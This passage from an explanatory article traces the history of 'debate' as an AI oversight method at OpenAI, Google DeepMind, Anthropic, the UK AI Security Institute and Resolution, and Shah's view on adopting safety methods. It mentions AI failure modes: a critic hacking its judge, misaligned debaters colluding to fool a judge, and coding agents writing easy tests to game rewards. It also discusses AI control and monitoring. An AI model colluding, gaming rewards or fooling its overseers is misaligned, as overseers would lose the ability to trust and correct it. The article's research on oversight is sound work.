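According to notes for an early 80,000 Hours interview with Paul Christiano, another author of the proposal, OpenAI was "actively trying to develop" debate. Irving then left for DeepMind, Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained what happened to the project. The departures and the unsolved problem are both plausible explanations, but they came too close together for an outsider to tell which mattered more.

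Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. At DeepMind, he had been lead author on the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, the plan that CriticGPT was meant to begin. At OpenAI, he co-wrote the 2022 work on self-critique and the papers on CriticGPT and prover-verifier games. In July 2023, OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new Superalignment team and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

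OpenAI kept studying how to supervise stronger models after Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate, had left, but someone with a different plan led the work. This is probably the main reason OpenAI's best-known results are about critics. That explanation is inferred from who worked where, since the company has not published a comparison of the two plans.

### Building toward debate at DeepMind

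Irving, who then led DeepMind's scalable alignment team, said in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) that work on debate was continuing but the full system did not exist yet. He said that long debates with many rounds would take a while longer and that researchers had not settled most of the major uncertainties.

Meanwhile, the team was building parts of the system, including GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. Every line of argument in a debate has to end in something the judge can check, and quotations give debaters more to end on than the limited set of facts everyone knows. GopherCite also let people ask about any topic. OpenAI had earlier concentrated on summaries, partly on the assumption that a judge would need only the article to check one. Irving found that assumption wrong, since a good summary may use outside information to explain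 jargon or convert a currency.

Irving had also changed his mind about the 2018 design, in which the judge was silent. He now thought that judges should be able to ask questions and say what they currently believed. A debater who wants to win has a reason to invite this, because it can't correct a misunderstanding that it discovers only in the verdict. Filan worried that debaters could use what they learned about a judge to manipulate that person. Irving replied that he would not feel safe with a malicious debater if its poor understanding of the judge were the only protection.

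Irving was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves, and less confident about the rest of the design. That forecast has held up well, as DeepSeek and Moonshot both train models to judge their own answers. In 2026 he said he believed that leading companies had been training against models' self-critique since OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, but that he did not know for certain because he had not worked at any of them in that period.

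Irving later left for the UK AI Security Institute, but debate research continued at Google DeepMind. Its researchers published inference-only experiments in 2024. In April 2025 about 30 of its staff published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which proposes using amplified oversight to help train an aligned model, and monitoring in case that fails. The large training experiment followed in August 2026.

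By then the judge's role had changed again. Kenton and colleagues expect models to judge the debates, while people write the rules, audit the results and revise the design. This is partly because an AI agent's attempt at a single task can be millions of tokens long, far too long for a person to judge quickly. Irving had wanted people to take a larger part in each debate, but people took no part in the debates in the 2026 experiment.

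Google DeepMind's debate research continued after its best-known supporter left, and by July 2026 a whole group was spending most of its effort on debate. The slow progress from experiments on judging to training therefore seems more likely to result from a hard technical problem, or from competition with other work, than from staff losses or neglect.

### Anthropic's 2023 project

Anthropic took up debate soon after its founding. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a senior author on the New York University experiments, called human-moderated debate between AI systems the main agenda in this line of work. Bowman traced the agenda to the 2018 proposal and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to turn it into a coherent plan.

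Ansh Radhakrishnan tried to train debaters at Anthropic in 2023. He and Bowman also worked on the 2024 experiments in which two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated short stories. That project included people from Anthropic, University College London and MATS, a program that pairs newer researchers with mentors. Anthropic is not publicly known to have trained debaters since 2023, or to have explained why it stopped publishing on the subject.

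The 2023 results may have been discouraging, since they showed no strong sign that better debaters helped the judge. But no one at Anthropic is publicly known to have given this as the reason, and the company may have continued the work without publishing it.

Irving's recollections suggest a different explanation. In 2018 or 2019, he and Amodei sketched a disagreement on a blackboard at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted that evidence from models at or below human level would carry over to much stronger ones. He later saw a small example of the problem at DeepMind. A chatbot called Sparrow had learned not to make racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

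Someone who holds the view Irving attributes to Amodei would put more effort into teaching a model good values, as Anthropic does with its constitution, and would need debate less. But Irving's account is one side's memory of an old conversation, and it doesn't show how Anthropic chose its projects. Irving thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine character training with some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Leike also joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead a team whose subjects included scalable oversight. Anthropic still works on the problem debate is meant to solve, and may simply prefer other solutions.

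### The UK institute and Resolution

Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute's alignment team worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues helped with this even though its argument was incomplete, because each gap became a research problem that others could take up.

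The institute also raised money for such research through a fund called the Alignment Project. Irving announced that it would start with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving and the alignment team considered about 100 very promising, but were £13 million to £17 million short of the money to fund them. The fund later grew to £30 million, about enough to close that gap. UK AISI quotes the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser in support of the project's search for provable guarantees, which are also the aim of most debate theory. But the fund covers alignment and control in general, so its size is a poor measure of how much money went to debate.

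In 2026 Irving left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organization first called Sequent. He told 80,000 Hours that he left for personal reasons, because his partner's life was better suited to the United States. Other members of the institute's alignment team also joined Resolution, including Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part alone is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project.

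Resolution studies debate as part of a program on scalable oversight, alongside separate work on learning theory, game theory and the personalities that models acquire in training. It hopes that these subjects will help one another. Learning theory, for instance, might predict which equilibria a training run will reach. Resolution points out that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria of debate.

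The founders also say they did not join an AI company because they believe safety research at these companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They add that a researcher who joins to pursue something else may be drawn into more urgent work. According to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Irving similarly thinks companies neglect theory because experiments have worked so well for them. This could count against debate, because its most impressive results are theorems.

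This is the most direct claim by any debate researcher that company priorities exclude methods like this. The people making it had a reason to stress what companies neglect, since they were raising money to do that work. For debate, the claim describes Google DeepMind poorly.

One drawback of Resolution's independence is that it doesn't train frontier models. Irving plans to show in theory or in small experiments that one algorithm overcomes a known obstacle and another fails, then urge companies to try the successful one in their own systems. The other outside groups depend on companies in the same way. Arcadia Alignment could test debate by sampling from a commercial model, and Elasky and colleagues could compare judges the same way, but only a developer can put debate into its own training runs.

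### What gets a safety method into a released model

In an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours on December 4, 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described how a company chooses safety methods. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google.

Shah's main point is that a model like Gemini is one set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes it safer can make it worse at something that seems unrelated, so the company can manage only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update. Shah advises outsiders to think of companies as apathetic, meaning they care about safety but are too busy to work out how to use a new idea themselves.

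According to Shah, outside research is most likely to help a company if it offers a solution or a way to measure something. A proposed solution should use the simplest method that works and come with evidence of how much computing power, delay and engineering it adds. Academic publishing tends to reward complicated methods, and papers often compare them with an obvious alternative that nobody has spent much time improving.

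Shah did not apply these points to debate or say why Google might not use it, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the research on debate.

| What Shah says a company considers | How debate compares |
| --- | --- |
| Does it solve a problem the company cares about? | Increasingly, as more rewards come from model judges that a policy can fool |
| How much computing power and delay does it add? | Slower training, but no delay for users, who see only the proposer's answer |
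| How many teams and systems does it involve? | It changes reinforcement learning, and the developer has to tune it again for new tasks |
| Does it make the model worse at anything else? | Unknown, especially if the model has also learned to play a dishonest critic |
| Is it the simplest method that works? | Often not, because a single critique or a better grader can do nearly as well |

Shah's account fits what the team has put into production. He says monitors are among the easier things to adopt, because they can run beside a finished model and alert someone when they find a problem. Debate would have to change the model's weights. Adding a dataset to post-training also changes the weights, but Shah considers that fairly easy as long as tests show no harm to other abilities. A developer can remove a bad dataset and train again, whereas a critic's bad behavior would be mixed with everything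 else the model learned in the same run.

Poor communication is unlikely to be what keeps debate out of training at Google DeepMind. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, was head of safety before becoming a co-leader of Gemini post-training, the stage in which debate would be used. Shah's team can only advise, and Google's chief executive can overrule it, but Dragan knows its research well and helps to run post-training.

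A lack of know-how may be a bigger problem. The notes for 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview from about two years earlier, stress that a company's managers must choose the right alignment methods and have the practical skill to apply them. Developers have used RLHF in products for years, but few people have trained a capable model by debate. The August 2026 experiment depended on details, such as the critic's word limit, that the researchers found by trial and error.

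### Whether debate is urgent yet

Shah also told 80,000 Hours that "debate just looks pretty pointless if you're not using reinforcement learning". He had expected since at least 2019 that developers would need reinforcement learning to build powerful systems, but many others were surprised when o1 and its successors relied on it. At the end of 2025, he thought training over long sequences of actions had only really begun that year.

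This makes it less surprising that no released model has been trained with debate in eight years, because for much of that time developers did little of the training that debate is meant to improve. But it doesn't explain the whole period. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF in 2022 and could in principle have used debate verdicts in place of ordinary human preferences. The models of the time were probably too weak to make this worthwhile, as GPT-4's poor performance as a debater in the New York experiment suggests.

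Shah became worried about misalignment because people would struggle to follow the arguments of superhuman systems, but he said in the same interview that this was basically not yet true of current systems. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and he expected the medium-term case for Gemini's safety to rest mainly on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what a model can do even if it is misaligned. Over the previous year or two, the team's needs had shifted toward people who would implement an obvious solution rather than look for the ideal one. Given these priorities, it makes sense for the team to study debate without rushing it into production.

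Debate also competes with other ideas inside the team, including myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Shah and Farquhar list alongside it. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then write code to pass them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward for passing also reinforces the earlier tests, so the agent can learn to write easy ones. MONA rewards the tests only for how useful they look to an overseer when the agent writes them. The agent gains nothing from easy tests that look bad, even if the overseer would never have connected them to the later success.

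Unlike debate, MONA doesn't need an overseer who can detect the whole trick. But its agent can't learn to take a step whose value the overseer fails to see. Shah suggested that debate could help the overseer judge each step, so the two methods could work together. A developer that wanted to start with the simpler method would still probably choose MONA, since it has no second player to train.

Irving is more impatient than Shah but doesn't claim that debate is ready. In June 2026 he said that current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. He took this as a sign that we can learn little about superhuman debaters from today's experiments. His observation is also the closest that any of debate's original proposers has come to a technical explanation for the state of debate today. It agrees with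 the finding that extra rounds rarely help models that are already trained, although one round of criticism was enough to improve training at Google DeepMind.

Competition between companies could delay adoption further. Irving suspects that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and he thinks a company in a close race would find it hard to accept the extra time and expense. He suggested that developers might be able to use methods two to ten times slower during a temporary pause. He was speaking about alignment methods in general, and the Google DeepMind results don't show that debate would be that much slower.

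### What the remaining debate researchers plan to do

Kenton and colleagues want to try debate on fuzzy tasks and to stop the critic from hacking the judge. To measure progress on those tasks, they suggest training a small policy with a small judge and checking the results with a more powerful model. The policy never trains against that model, so it has less opportunity to learn the model's weaknesses. The check would still miss any mistake that the small judge and the more powerful model both make.

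Kenton and colleagues also think a developer could use debate after training, by occasionally running the full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behavior. Two debaters that were already misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers would first train the model by debate while it was still unlikely to collude. They give no date for either plan and do not name a Gemini model that would use debate.
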